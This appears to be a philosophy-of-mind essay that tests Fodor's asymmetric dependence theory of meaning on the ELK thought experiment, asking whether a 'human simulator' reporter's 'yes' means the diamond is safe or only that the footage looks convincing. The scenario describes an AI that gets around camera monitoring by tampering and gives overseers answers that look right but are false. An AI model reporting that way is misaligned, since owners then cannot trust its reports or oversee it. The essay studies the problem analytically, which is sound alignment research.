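### Three differences from Fodor's problem

Even where the vault raises the question of content, its rival content is harder to dismiss than the one in the case of the horse and the cow. *Horse or cow on a dark night* looks like a content made up for the sake of argument, and one might hope to dismiss it for that reason. "D or T" also contains an "or", but in the model it holds exactly when V does, and V is a single property, that of being a scene that would convince a careful person. People have uses for this property, as a forger does in wanting a painting to have it.

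*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* raises the possibility that the predictor already contains information about what humans think, and that a reporter could translate this more easily than the full truth about the scene. A rule that favours simple contents might then favour contents about appearances over contents about diamonds.

Causal theories have faced rival interpretations of this kind before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze, which helps it survive. The neurons might represent dogs or *dog-look-alikes*, since a rabbit that freezes at anything resembling a dog survives just as well. Some philosophers answer that the neurons' success depends on dogs, because only real dogs eat rabbits. A similar answer does not seem to work for the vault. The owner wants a diamond and not a picture of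 one, but the reporter was trained on labels, not on the owner's wishes, and the labels would have matched appearances even when those were misleading.

Mariano makes a related point about Fodor's theory. Two or more properties that nobody would normally call disjunctive may each have a lawful connection to the same symbol. So the problem remains even when the rival content contains no "or". The previous section's argument against a law about *horses or cows* will not be enough to solve the problem for the vault, where a law about the diamond competes with a law about appearances.

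The two problems also differ in that the reporter's "yes" already has a public meaning. Philosophers distinguish *derived* meaning, which depends on a shared convention, from *underived* meaning, which does not. The symbol "%" means *percent* because people agreed to use it that way. Causal theories try to explain the underived meaning of thoughts, which depends on no such agreement. If an owner asks in English whether the diamond is in the vault and the screen shows "yes", the answer means that the diamond is there. If the diamond is gone, the answer is false, however the reporter works.

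Convention settles only what the owner may take the word on the screen to mean, so it does not close the content gap in the vault case. Imagine a dashboard light labelled "oil low" that a careless mechanic has connected to the clock. When it comes on at noon and the car has plenty of oil, its message is false by convention, although nothing in the light's workings has anything to do with oil. The human simulator might be like this light, or it might be like a person with a mistaken belief about the diamond. We cannot tell which from the word on the screen, and an honest answer must match what the system itself takes to be the case.

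Fodor's condition could apply to the reporter's inner state just before it answers, or to the answer itself, without regard to the convention. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, some philosophers who study animal communication explain the content of signals, such as the cries of vervet monkeys that have seen an eagle or a snake, without deriving it from the content of the animals' thoughts. If we treat the reporter's "yes" as this kind of signal and set aside its English meaning, we can compare it with "horse".

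The last difference is that a horse causes the thought "horse" by being there to be seen, while the predictor forecasts what will happen if the vault carries out certain actions. The diamond's position tomorrow cannot cause today's answer. Many of the events it forecasts will never happen, because the vault carries out only one of the action sequences it considers. Fodor wrote that "no symbol can be an effect of something merely possible". Taken literally, the law that diamonds cause "yes" would fail his first clause for most of the questions the owner wants to ask.

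A defender could point out that Fodor cared more about properties than about particular events. *Naturalizing Meaning* (Rønning 2008) quotes a 1990 passage in which Fodor calls lawful relations among properties "deeper" than counterfactual truths about individuals. On this view, it would not matter that no particular future diamond produces an answer. But Fodor's clause also requires causes, and a lawful relation can hold without one thing causing the other, as when a falling barometer is reliably followed by a storm.

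A better repair is to describe D as a fact about the present. D holds if carrying out a proposed sequence of actions, starting from the vault as it is now, would leave the diamond in place. It can hold even if nobody carries out the sequence. The present arrangement of the vault affects the camera, the camera and the proposed actions affect the predictor, and the predictor affects the reporter. "Diamonds cause 'yes'" then becomes shorthand for a law that connects D with the answer. This moves the theory some distance from Fodor's examples, but keeps it close to what the owner wants to know when choosing a plan.

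### What it means to pick out the honest reporter

Fodor's condition could pick out the honest reporter by giving each reporter's answers the right content. Assuming we know how both reporters work, the theory should imply that the direct translator's "yes" means that the diamond is in the vault, and it should also imply what the human simulator's "yes" means. This is the content gap, the kind of gap Fodor designed his condition for. The result might still disappoint the owner. If the human simulator's "yes" means that the scene would convince a person, its answer in the bottom row is true. Both reporters then give only true answers, but their answers are about different things.

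An engineer with a finished reporter may instead want to find out which kind it is. Fodor's condition helps with this only if the engineer can discover which dependencies hold, so a correct account of what makes "yes" mean *diamond* might not help in examining a particular network. In the passage Rønning quotes, Fodor is "quite certain" that one can know a lawful relation holds while having little idea which counterfactuals are true because of it. But the engineer needs to know counterfactuals about this reporter, such as whether it would still say "yes" to a tampered scene if diamonds no longer had any effect on it.

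The engineer might not even need a theory of content. Suppose an accomplice secretly removes the diamond and doctors the camera so well that no labeller could tell. The accomplice knows the truth, so a single answer from the reporter would show whether it is the direct translator or the human simulator. But this test covers only tricks people can devise, and the owner is worried about tricks that only the AI could find.

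Developers need training that *produces* an honest reporter, and Christiano and colleagues set the task of finding it. Friedl and colleagues likewise define the problem as a search for a training strategy that produces a capable and honest reporter. They contrast this with auction design. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Bidders reveal this private information because the auctioneer actually hands over the object. A reporter in use receives no such reward for an honest answer, so training must dispose it to answer honestly without one.

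For this purpose, a correct theory of content would describe the dependence that the reporter's answers ought to have, but the developers would still need a training method that favours reporters with that dependence.

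## What does Fodor's condition say about each reporter?

Suppose engineers know exactly how each reporter arrives at its answers, so that only the content gap remains. Each reporter's "yes" has three candidate contents: that the diamond is in the vault (D), that undetectable tampering has occurred (T), and that the video shows a diamond (V). Under Fodor's condition, "yes" means D if every other law about what causes "yes" depends on the law that diamonds cause it, and that law depends on none of the others. The same goes for T and V. Neither Fodor nor Christiano and colleagues apply the condition to a reporter, so the results below are inferences. Critics of Fodor did, however, use several of the same steps in arguments about mice, shrews and minerals.

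Some of the tests involve better cameras that expose the tampering, so T cannot mean undetectable tampering. T will instead stand for a particular method of tampering that present cameras cannot reveal, such as feeding a recorded picture of the diamond into the camera's cable.

### The direct translator

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages. It first infers what is happening in the vault, and then extracts a forecast video from the result. The direct translator takes the diamond's location from the first stage and does not use the video.

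Tampering does not cause the translator to answer "yes". If the diamond is gone and a recording plays, the translator answers "no". If the diamond is still there and a recording plays, the translator answers "yes", but it would have done so without the recording. Fodor counts only causes that produce a symbol because they are of the relevant kind, and the recording does not help produce this "yes". So there is no law connecting tampering to "yes" to which Fodor's condition could apply.

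The video is a slightly better candidate, because videos that show a diamond usually go with the answer "yes". On Putnam's loose reading of Fodor's laws, where a law may claim only that one kind of thing frequently causes another, someone might want to count this as a law too. It would be a mistake, since the video and the answer are separate products of the predictor's first stage. But even if we allow the law, it depends on the law about diamonds:

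- Suppose diamonds no longer caused "yes", because engineers had cut the link between the reporter and the predictor's record of where the diamond is. Diamond-like videos would no longer go with "yes" either.
- Suppose instead that during every plan a filter slid across the lens and made the pedestal look empty. The predictor has to take account of the filter to forecast the video correctly, so it would still place the diamond on the pedestal, and the translator would still answer "yes". Diamond-like videos would no longer go with that answer, but diamonds would.

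D therefore beats V, and the direct translator's "yes" means that the diamond is in the vault. (The predictor works from evidence, which is a further candidate that the three-statement model leaves out.)

*Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy* (Aydede, 1997) includes robustness in its statement of Fodor's theory. Robustness is the requirement that a symbol also have causes other than the thing it means. In the four-case model, only the diamond makes the translator answer "yes", so the reporter fails this test for meaning because it never makes a mistake. A real predictor would make mistakes, such as taking a good glass replica for the diamond, and the translator would pass them on. The requirement is therefore more of a problem for the idealised reporter than for one that somebody might build, and the three-clause version of the condition does not include it.

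### What the human simulator responds to

Anything that affects the human simulator's answer does so through the video and the actions. A diamond in the room affects what the camera picks up, while a recording replaces the camera's picture farther down the cable. In both cases the simulator receives video that appears to show a diamond, predicts that a person would be convinced the diamond is there, and answers "yes".

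No person watches the video at that point. If the vault's staff went home, or changed their minds about what diamonds look like, a finished simulator would answer as before. A person's judgement would be another effect of the same video, not a step towards the simulator's answer. The first clause of Fodor's condition requires a cause, and a cause of the simulator's "yes" is the pattern in the video that convinces people as they now are. V should be understood as the presence of that pattern. The "yes" doesn't mean *a human would believe that the diamond is there*, because that belief plays no part in producing the answer. Human judgements did shape the simulator during training, but Fodor's condition concerns what depends on what at a single time.

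The law that diamonds cause "yes" thus has two links, one from the diamond to the video and one from the video to the answer. The law about tampering also has two links, and the second is the same. What the condition implies depends on which link we break.

### Diamonds stop showing on camera

Suppose again that a filter slides across the lens during every plan and makes the pedestal look empty. The simulator now answers "no" when the diamond is safe. But tampering still causes "yes", because a recording enters the cable behind the lens, where the filter can't affect it. The law about tampering still holds without the law about diamonds, so it does not depend on that law, and this rules out D.

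V passes the same test. If the simulator stopped responding to diamond-like videos, neither diamonds nor recordings would make it answer "yes". If diamonds stopped showing on camera, or somebody found a way to expose recordings, a diamond-like video would still make it answer "yes". The laws about diamonds and recordings therefore depend on the law about videos, which depends on neither of them, so "yes" means that the video shows a diamond and is true even when the diamond is gone and a recording is playing.

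The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same result for a person whose "dog" symbol responds to dogs only through a single visual appearance. Changing how dogs look would break the law connecting dogs to the symbol but not the law connecting the appearance to it, so the symbol would mean the appearance. The encyclopedia calls the assumption of a single appearance unrealistic, since people also hear and smell dogs. But it is nearly true of the human simulator, which is designed to respond to diamonds only through one video feed.

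The filter also illustrates the objection in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* about unshared parts of a mechanism, because light from the diamond has to pass through the lens but a recording does not.

### The reporter stops responding to the video

If we now leave the camera and the cable alone but change the reporter so that it no longer answers "yes" to diamond-like videos, neither diamonds nor recordings will cause "yes". Breaking the law about recordings without touching the camera requires the same change, so it also breaks the law about diamonds. Each law depends on the other, so neither D nor T meets the condition. V fails too, because with the camera unchanged, anything that breaks the law about diamonds also breaks the law about videos.

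The same kind of result arises with jade. Until the 1860s people took jade to be a single mineral, but some of it is jadeite and some is nephrite, which have different chemical compositions. Before anyone could tell the minerals apart, a person's "jade" symbol could not have meant *jadeite* or *nephrite* by Fodor's condition, because if either mineral had not caused the symbol, the other would not have caused it either. Nor could it have meant *jade*, covering both minerals, because breaking the law about either mineral would have broken the law about jade. The encyclopedia credits this objection to Adams and Aizawa (1994) and, in implicit form, to McLaughlin (1991).

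According to the encyclopedia, nothing satisfies the condition in such a case. Aydede concludes from the same symmetry that the content is disjunctive. He imagines two communities before modern chemistry that live in different parts of a wood and cannot reach each other. One has H₂O in its streams and the other has XYZ, an imaginary liquid that seems just like water. Fodor held that their "water" symbols differ in meaning. Aydede replies that a person in either community would apply the symbol to both liquids, and that these dispositions depend on each other equally, so the symbol means *H₂O or XYZ* in both places.

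Fodor's condition alone does not support this last step, because it gives a symbol a content only when one law is basic. Aydede also needs the principle that if several causes are equally basic, all of them belong to the content. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, presents this as part of Fodor's picture, in which the two connections are equally basic for a concept that really is disjunctive. With this principle, the simulator's "yes" means *D or T*. In the model, *D or T* holds exactly when V does, so the answer is again true when the diamond is gone and a recording plays.

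A disjunctive meaning is easy to accept for "jade" because, as Boghossian notes in *Naturalizing Content*, the word now covers both minerals. But nobody who learned about the recording would say that the vault had contained a diamond of the other sort. Cummins also gives an example where equal dependence seems to leave a single meaning in place. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. One girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and could not recognise one. Her symbol is connected to shrews only because the tribe wants mice, and to mice only because she practised on shrews, yet Cummins says that it means *mouse*. Fodor can answer that the example is about how she learned the symbol, which his theory ignores. A defender of the simulator's honesty has the same difficulty. It would help to say that the developers wanted to hear about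 diamonds, but Fodor's condition cannot mention what they wanted.

Fodor tried several ways to rule out disjunctive contents, and they give strange results when applied to the vault. In 1994 he conceded that cases like jade occur but thought it "reasonable to treat them as accidents". Undetectable tampering would not be an accident, because the vault's search procedure favours plans whose videos look good, whether or not the diamond is safe.

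In an earlier footnote, which Aydede discusses, Fodor appealed to distance. A person's "water" means only H₂O if the nearest XYZ is too far away to reach in a lifetime, but it means both if XYZ is so close that the person has missed it by chance. By this test, "yes" means D during training, because the AI that runs the vault is too weak to tamper without anyone noticing. When an AI that is strong enough takes over, "yes" means *D or T*. The reporter is the same, but a "yes" that would have been false is now true, even though the owner needs it to count as false. Aydede's objection to the appeal to distance is more general. What people can reach depends on their technology and even their taboos, and he doubts that anyone could say what counts as within reach without being arbitrary.

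Fodor also considered requiring that a symbol can mean X only if Xs have actually caused some of its tokenings. Undetectable tampering never occurs in training, so this would exclude T at first. Boghossian shows that the requirement is not enough by imagining ABC, a liquid that differs from water only under conditions no human could survive, such as the gravity inside a black hole. If traces of ABC in lakes and rivers have sometimes caused "water", the requirement no longer excludes ABC, although intuitively "water" still does not apply to it. In the vault, tampering would likewise meet the requirement after the first successful recording.

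### Better cameras expose the tampering

Fodor's defenders can get the verdict they want by breaking the two laws in different places. To break the law about diamonds, they change the simulator so that diamond-like videos no longer make it answer "yes". This also breaks the law about tampering. To break the law about tampering, they change the cameras. Christiano and colleagues mention the possibility of many cameras that watch one another, which might show somebody opening the cable. A careful viewer would then no longer believe the recording, so the simulator would answer "no". Diamonds would still look like diamonds and cause "yes". The dependence is now asymmetric, so the simulator's "yes" means that the diamond is in the vault, and its answer is false when the present cameras show it a recording.

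This verdict holds only if V is not a candidate. Changing the reporter breaks both the law about diamonds and the law about videos, so Fodor's condition can select D over T but not over V. Boghossian reads Fodor's theory as applying only to distal causes (things out in the world), and that reading excludes V.

Cummins found the same pattern in mice and shrews. Both make a person think "mouse" because both look mousy. Changing how either animal looks to the person can stop that animal from prompting "mouse" without affecting the other. Fodor gets his asymmetry only if we break the shrew law by changing how shrews look, but break the mouse law by changing how the person responds to the mousy look. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against evaluating the two claims by different rules, but he thinks that doing so leaves only "a technically defensible equivalence" and no explanation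 of meaning.

The distance between worlds does not seem to justify the difference in treatment. Making diamonds in general invisible is surely a larger change than improving a camera. In the vault, though, it takes only a filter on one lens, which looks no more remote than a set of new cameras. A defender could reply that the filter only interferes with a law that still holds, as a blindfold would for the walker who sees horses. But new cameras also change the conditions between the object and the reporter, so by the same reasoning they merely help. Someone who accepts the lamp in the field as a way of breaking the law about cows should accept the filter as well.

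Another of Fodor's arguments supports using better cameras to test the law about tampering. In 1990 he said that people have a settled policy of using "water" for one kind of stuff. In a nearby world where they could tell H₂O from XYZ, they would call only H₂O "water", and he took this to show that the law about XYZ depends on the law about H₂O. But a policy is an intention, and the theory isn't allowed to mention intentions, so for symbols in the brain he relied on what a symbol would track if the kinds were distinguishable. The simulator passes this test, because it would answer "yes" only to diamonds if the cameras revealed every recording.

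Aydede objects that anyone who learns to tell the liquids apart has acquired new dispositions, whereas Fodor's condition concerns the dispositions the person has now. Taken literally, this objection would rule out too much, since a reporter that no longer answers "yes" to diamond-like videos has changed its dispositions too. A milder version would rule out only new abilities to tell things apart. Even this version has less force in the vault, because better cameras can distinguish diamonds from recordings without changing the reporter. It was already disposed to answer "no" to a video that would not convince a person.

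The argument from better cameras has a limit, which Boghossian's two imaginary liquids illustrate. XYZ can be distinguished from water in circumstances that people could reach, but ABC can't. Some tampering is like XYZ, because a camera somebody could build would expose it. Other tampering may be like ABC, because a search for convincing videos would also be a search for ways around the new cameras. In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam thinks it remote that people could spot every false soldier, and a world whose cameras expose *every* method of tampering is remote for the same reason. So the simulator would be mistaken about some recordings, but the symmetry would return for others.

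Learning about tampering might also break both laws at once. Cummins suggests that people who find out about shrews might become unsure whenever they see either animal. If the owners learned that perfect recordings were possible, a careful viewer might no longer trust any video of the diamond. A simulator of that viewer would stop answering "yes" to diamonds as well as recordings.

### The verdicts side by side

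| Reporter | How the diamond law fails | How the tampering law fails | What "yes" means | Answer when the diamond is gone and a recording plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | The reporter no longer uses the predictor's record of the diamond | There is no such law | D | "no", true |
| Human simulator | A filter hides diamonds from the camera | Better cameras expose recordings | V | "yes", true |
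| Human simulator | The reporter no longer responds to diamond-like videos | The reporter no longer responds to diamond-like videos | No candidate qualifies (*D or T* if equal causes make a content disjunctive) | "yes", with no settled truth value (true if the content is *D or T*) |
| Human simulator | The reporter no longer responds to diamond-like videos | Better cameras expose recordings | D, provided that V is not a candidate | "yes", false |

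Fodor's condition can distinguish the two reporters if D and V are the only candidates and we may break a law at any link. The translator's "yes" is then about the diamond, and the simulator's is about the video. This result does not depend on anyone's intentions, and it matches how Christiano and colleagues describe the two designs.

But Fodor wanted symbols to mean things in the world and not the looks of those things, so he would prefer to remove V from the list. The result for the simulator then depends entirely on how we break the laws. If we change the reporter in both tests, neither D nor T qualifies. If we use better cameras to break the law about tampering, the simulator's "yes" means the same as the translator's and is sometimes wrong. For the filter, the laws about diamonds and tampering can each fail without the other, so neither is basic once V is removed. The direct translator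 avoids this problem in the model because its "yes" has no cause that competes with the diamond.

### Is a person who sees horses in the same position?

The walker's thought "horse" has the same structure as the simulator's answer, because horses and cows on dark nights both cause the thought through a horse-like look. The world in which horses look like camels corresponds to the filter, and in that world the look is basic. To get the meaning *horse*, Fodor has to break the law about horses by changing something in the walker's head, and the law about cows by lighting the field with a lamp. The same choice of how to break each law arises in the example the theory was meant to explain, so the uncertainty about the simulator is not peculiar to machines.

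The walker is better placed than the simulator in one respect, because anybody can tell a cow from a horse by finding a lamp, waiting for daylight or walking across the field. These ordinary checks make it plausible that the law about cows is the one that fails first. No such check can reveal undetectable tampering. People are in the simulator's position only in cases like jade before the 1860s, or the diseases that, as Cummins remarks, even doctors confuse.

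A person can also detect a horse in more than one way, by its look, smell or sound, so no single appearance links horses to "horse" as the video links diamonds to the simulator's "yes". This makes it harder to claim that "horse" means a look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, having several ways to detect horses may leave the symbol with no basic law. Somebody who no longer responded to the look of a horse could still recognise one by its sound, so the law about horses does not depend on the law about the look. The law about the look does not depend on the law about horses either, because horses could change their appearance.

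A deeper difference between the walker and the simulator is their access to information that would correct them. The walker's only evidence is a dark shape in a field. The simulator is connected to a predictor that has already taken the recording into account, but it still bases its answer on the video. An owner would see the walker's thought as an honest mistake, but might well not say the same of the simulator's answer. Fodor's condition does not capture this difference because it concerns only what causes the "yes", not what the rest of the system has worked out.

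## Is the honest reporter talking about the diamond or about its own evidence?

By Fodor's condition, the direct translator's "yes" meant that the diamond is in the vault, but the only other candidates for its meaning were tampering and the video. Light, a camera, the footage and the predictor's internal state lie between the diamond and the answer, and each also helps to cause "yes". If the answer is about one of these nearer causes, it reports on the system's own evidence and can be true when the diamond is gone.

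### Dogs and the look of dogs

Philosophers call the choice between nearer and farther causes the *distality problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of the steps between a dog and the thought "dog", such as a pattern on the retina or, if the dog barks, a vibration of the eardrum and the movement of a small bone in the ear. A causal theory has to explain why the symbol means *dog* and not one of these steps.

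Fodor took up the problem in his 1990 essay. In its simplest form, already described, dogs cause "dog" only through one visual pattern. The law connecting the pattern to "dog" is then basic, so "dog" means the pattern. Someone who says "dog" on seeing a fox that produces the same pattern makes no mistake, because the pattern is there.

Dretske's theory also seems to favour nearer causes. Cohen's *Information and Content* explains that the sound of a doorbell usually carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button. To avoid giving a signal too many contents, Dretske excluded any information that is nested in other information the signal carries. The ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so this rule excludes the button press from the signal's content but not the ringing. But if a particular vibration in the ear carries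 the information that the bell is ringing, the same rule excludes the ringing too.

The rule has this effect only if the hearer's belief carries information about that particular vibration. If many different vibrations could have produced the belief, it does not show which one occurred. Fodor's reply to the distality problem also relies on there being many routes, since he held that those from dogs to "dog" are too numerous and open-ended for any one to be basic. A person can see a dog, hear it bark, feel its fur or notice that the lead is missing from its hook. If barking no longer made them think "dog", the sight of a dog still would. The law about dogs therefore does not depend on the law about barks, so "dog" does not mean *bark*, and the same argument excludes each of the other routes.

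An opponent could join all the routes with "or" and propose the whole list as the meaning. But almost anything can make a person think of dogs, given suitable beliefs, so the list is open-ended and seems an unlikely meaning for a simple symbol.

Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, find two reasons in Fodor's essay to think his theory avoids proximal meanings, and they challenge his reasoning. One difficulty, which also arises for horses, is that ruling out each proximal pattern as the meaning does not make the law about dogs basic unless Fodor breaks that law by changing the thinker rather than the dogs.

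### The vector that the reporter reads

In the design that Christiano and colleagues describe, the reporter is a second output attached to the predictor, and it shares all the computation used to work out what is happening in the vault. It has no camera of its own. In the simplest case, it receives only a fixed-length list of numbers, a *vector*, which records the predictor's internal state. Here, the *diamond pattern* means whatever arrangement of these numbers makes the direct translator answer "yes".

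Suppose engineers disconnect the camera and feed the predictor noise. Diamonds no longer produce the diamond pattern, so they no longer cause "yes". But if the engineers type the pattern into the vector by hand, the translator still answers "yes". Suppose instead that they leave the camera alone and stop the translator from responding to the pattern. Then neither the pattern nor a diamond causes "yes". So the law that diamonds cause "yes" depends on the law that the pattern causes "yes", but not the other way around.

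This is the simple version of the dog example, except that the single route is real here, because developers built the reporter to read one vector. The condition implies that the honest reporter's "yes" means that the predictor is in a certain state. If a good glass replica puts the predictor in that state, "yes" is still true. The honest reporter could never be wrong, because its answers would be about the predictor's state and not about the diamond.

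The human simulator reads the same vector as the translator, so its "yes" would also be about part of that vector, the numbers from which the predictor produces its forecast, rather than about the video. When the diamond is gone and a recording plays, the translator's "no" and the simulator's "yes" would both be true, because they concern different parts of the vector. The asymmetric dependence condition could still distinguish the two reporters, but neither reporter's answers would be about the vault.

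People may be in a similar position to the reporter. Fodor's reply works well at the eyes and ears, where many routes lead to the thought "dog". But these routes have to meet further inside the brain, since seeing a dog and hearing a bark can lead to the same thought. If they meet one step before the thought, a single brain state stands in the same relation to "dog" as the diamond pattern does to "yes". Fodor's reply never excluded such a state. This gap is harder to ignore in the reporter's case, because its bottleneck is already known.

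A defender of Fodor could treat the diamond pattern as the symbol and say that the word on the screen only passes it on. The pattern could not then mean itself, because nothing causes itself. For this reason, Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, deny that a belief's content can be its own occurrence. This leaves open what the pattern means, and whether enough causal routes lead from the world to it for Fodor's reply to work.

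The predictor has many routes to the diamond pattern, even though its only inputs are camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions. Pictures of a stone glittering on the pedestal, of the stone's shadow as a lamp moves, or of a thief leaving with an empty bag can each produce the pattern. If the engineers made the predictor ignore shadows, the other pictures would still produce it. So the pattern does not mean any particular picture, just as "dog" does not mean *bark*. Adding microphones and scales to the vault would create more routes, although all of them would still reach the reporter through the vector.

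Open-endedness is harder to find in the predictor than in a person, who keeps learning new signs of dogs. Once trained, a network accepts inputs of a fixed size, and its settings determine which of them produce the diamond pattern, so the list of those inputs is finite, though far too long to write down. But Fodor's condition concerns what depends on what at a single time, and at any one time a person's dispositions are fixed too. His reply therefore works for both people and the predictor if it needs only a list too varied to correspond to any single property, but it faces a problem with both if the list must never end.

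Treating the pattern as the symbol therefore puts the predictor in roughly the position of a person, but it leaves the reporter with no content of its own. The translator's reports are about the diamond only if the predictor's state is, and the human simulator repeats another part of the same vector.

Fodor's second defence keeps the answer "yes" as the symbol. In 1990 he considered a causal chain in which As cause Bs and Bs cause Cs. The law that As cause Cs depends on the law that Bs cause Cs, and not the other way round, but he denied that Cs therefore mean B. Under his robustness requirement, Cs can mean B only if something other than a B sometimes causes a C. The diamond pattern causes *every* "yes" that the translator gives, so it fails this requirement, and "yes" does not mean the pattern. The complete bottleneck that made the objection so strong therefore also counts against the pattern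 as the nearer content.

However, robustness does not make "yes" about the diamond. The second clause requires every other law about what causes "yes" to depend on the law about diamonds, and the law about the pattern does not, so Fodor would also have to exclude the pattern from the other causes. The defence is also fragile. Suppose a small fault made the translator answer "yes" to a few vectors that closely resemble the usual ones. The usual pattern would then no longer cause every "yes", and the new causes would plausibly depend on it, so "yes" would be about the pattern. It would be strange if such a small fault changed the meaning of every answer.

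### The argument in probabilities

Roche and Sober also found the preference for nearer causes in theories that use only causes and probabilities, so it does not come only from Fodor's way of breaking laws. According to one such theory, a symbol means whatever makes the symbol most probable, and according to another, it means whatever the symbol makes most probable. They examined eight basic theories, two of which turned out to be equivalent, and 240 combinations of them.

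They set each theory two tasks. To solve the disjunction problem, a theory must be able to select *dog* over *dog or fox*. To solve the distality problem, it must be able to select the dog over both a nearer cause, such as a state of the retina, and a farther one. A theory succeeds at each task if at least one set of probabilities gives the right answer, even if nothing in the world has those probabilities. They call solving both problems "the hard problem".

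An example with invented numbers shows why distality is difficult. Suppose the diamond is present in 50 of 100 scenes, and the translator answers "yes" exactly when the predictor's diamond pattern occurs. The pattern is absent in five scenes with the diamond and occurs in five scenes with a glass replica.

| | Diamond pattern, answer "yes" | No diamond pattern, answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 45 | 5 |
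| Diamond gone | 5 | 45 |

The reporter answers "yes" in 90% of the scenes with a diamond but in 100% of the scenes with the pattern. On the theory that "yes" means whatever makes "yes" most probable, it therefore means the pattern. Another theory is that "yes" means the candidate whose probability it raises most. A "yes" raises the probability of a diamond from 50% to 90% and that of the pattern from 50% to 100%, so on this theory too it means the pattern.

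Other numbers would give the same result for these two theories. The pattern *screens off* the diamond from the answer, which means that once we know whether the pattern is there, learning about the diamond does not change the probability of "yes". Roche and Sober use an equation that follows from this, which for the vault becomes:

Pr(yes given diamond) − Pr(yes) = F × [Pr(yes given pattern) − Pr(yes)]

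where F = [Pr(pattern given diamond) − Pr(pattern)] ÷ [1 − Pr(pattern)].

In the example, F is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The pattern raises the probability of "yes" by 0.5, so the diamond raises it by 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Whenever the predictor sometimes misses a diamond, F is less than 1, and the diamond makes less difference to the answer than the pattern does.

One of the basic theories, that a symbol means whatever is most probable given the symbol, can solve the distality problem. Suppose the diamond is present in 80 of 100 scenes, but the pattern occurs in only 40, all of them with a diamond. The reporter answers "yes" in those 40 scenes and also, at random, in 30 of the other 60, of which 20 contain the diamond. The diamond is then present for 60 of the 70 "yes" answers (86%) and the pattern for only 40 (57%), so on this theory "yes" is about the diamond.

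This would not reassure the owner. The theory takes "yes" to be about the diamond only because the reporter often says "yes" when the pattern is absent. If a translator says "yes" only when the pattern is present, the probability of the pattern given "yes" is 1, and no other candidate can exceed that. So on this theory, a reporter could be talking about the diamond only if it read the vector badly.

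The same theory also doesn't solve the disjunction problem. "Diamond or replica" can't be less probable than "diamond", and it is more probable if replicas ever cause a "yes". None of the 240 combinations solves both problems. Roche and Sober found a further theory that solves both by comparing the squares of the probabilities before and after the symbol occurs, but they see no good reason to use squares rather than cubes. This theory also fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem in which both dogs and foxes raise the probability of "dog".

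They also discuss a suggestion that resembles Fodor's reply. If dogs cause different retinal states on different occasions, "dog" may make a dog more probable than any one of those states. They answer that a dog may still be no more probable than the disjunction of those states. The suggestion does not apply to the direct translator, because a single pattern precedes every "yes".

Roche and Sober's result limits what developers could learn from a table of how often diamonds, patterns and answers occur together. Even with perfect records of that kind, the diamond would not be the meaning of "yes" on any of the 247 theories Roche and Sober tested first, unless the developers gave up on solving the disjunction problem. The result does not refute Fodor, because his condition uses dependence between laws as well as probabilities.

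Marc Artiga and Miguel Ángel Sebastián (2020) had raised a similar difficulty about a region of the brain that responds to faces. In a passage that Roche and Sober quote, they point out that neurons in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, are also active whenever a face is in view. Theories on which a brain state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical connection to would then imply that the face region represents those neurons. Even if a rule excluded other brain states, *face-looking thing* would probably remain a rival to *face*.

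Peter Schulte (2018) offers a more hopeful answer, based on perceptual constancy. A white wall looks white at noon and at dusk, although the light reaching the eye differs. A visual state that stays the same through such changes seems to be about the wall and not the light. The predictor does something similar when it allows for a filter on the lens and still places the diamond on the pedestal, which suggests that its state is about something beyond the footage. However, this does not rule out that the state itself is what the reporter is talking about, because the predictor's diamond pattern also stays the same through these changes. Justin Garson questioned Schulte's proposal in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (2019).

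### Does the predictor know where the diamond is?

Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must "know" about tampering to forecast what a doctored camera will show. They consider facts about tampering straightforward, since people understand what it means for a camera to show, or not show, what is happening in a room.

Their argument suggests an informal criterion. A model knows a fact if it has a feature that tracks the fact and lowers the model's *loss* because it tracks the fact. The loss is the penalty for wrong forecasts, which training is designed to reduce. The word "because" excludes features that match the fact by coincidence and contribute nothing to the forecasts.

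This criterion resembles the theories that explain content by biological function. Cohen describes the usual version, in which a signal has the function of carrying some information if earlier signals of the same type were selected because they carried it. Here a lower loss takes the place of survival. Fodor could not simply add the criterion to his condition, because the criterion concerns the history of training and his condition concerns a single time. But it might provide a reason to prefer the diamond to the diamond pattern, which his condition does not. The pattern lowers the loss because it tracks something that affects the camera, rather than itself.

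Suppose the camera turns away from the pedestal to face a wall for a minute and then turns back. A predictor that kept track of the diamond could forecast what the camera would show on its return, while one that registered only the current picture would have no basis for that forecast. The feature lowers the loss because it tracks the diamond, so the criterion favours the diamond over the present footage as what the feature represents.

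A subtler rival is that *the camera would show a diamond if it looked*. A feature that tracked this would lower the loss just as much as one that tracked the diamond. Cohen describes the same difficulty for a frog that snaps at flies. If every small moving black object around the frog is a fly, then a state that tracks small moving black objects gets the frog the same food as a state that tracks flies. In the predictor's case, if somebody replaced the diamond with a replica that no camera could distinguish from it, the camera would still show a diamond even though the diamond was gone. Since the loss depends only on footage, nothing in training would encourage the predictor to distinguish the two contents.

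Roche and Sober point out that causal theories reject contents about the future, because future events cannot cause present beliefs. This objection would exclude the rival, which concerns what the camera will show, but it would also exclude the owner's question about whether the diamond will stay in place. The owner's question avoids the objection if D is described as a fact about the present, namely that carrying out a plan from the vault's current state would leave the diamond in place. The rival can be redescribed in the same way, since it is equally a fact about the present that carrying out the plan would lead the camera to show a diamond.

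An appeal to purpose also fails to show that the reporter is talking about the diamond. Unlike a rabbit's survival, which depends on real dogs, a predictor's loss depends only on footage, so a predictor that lost track of every diamond would still get a perfect score if it forecast every picture correctly.

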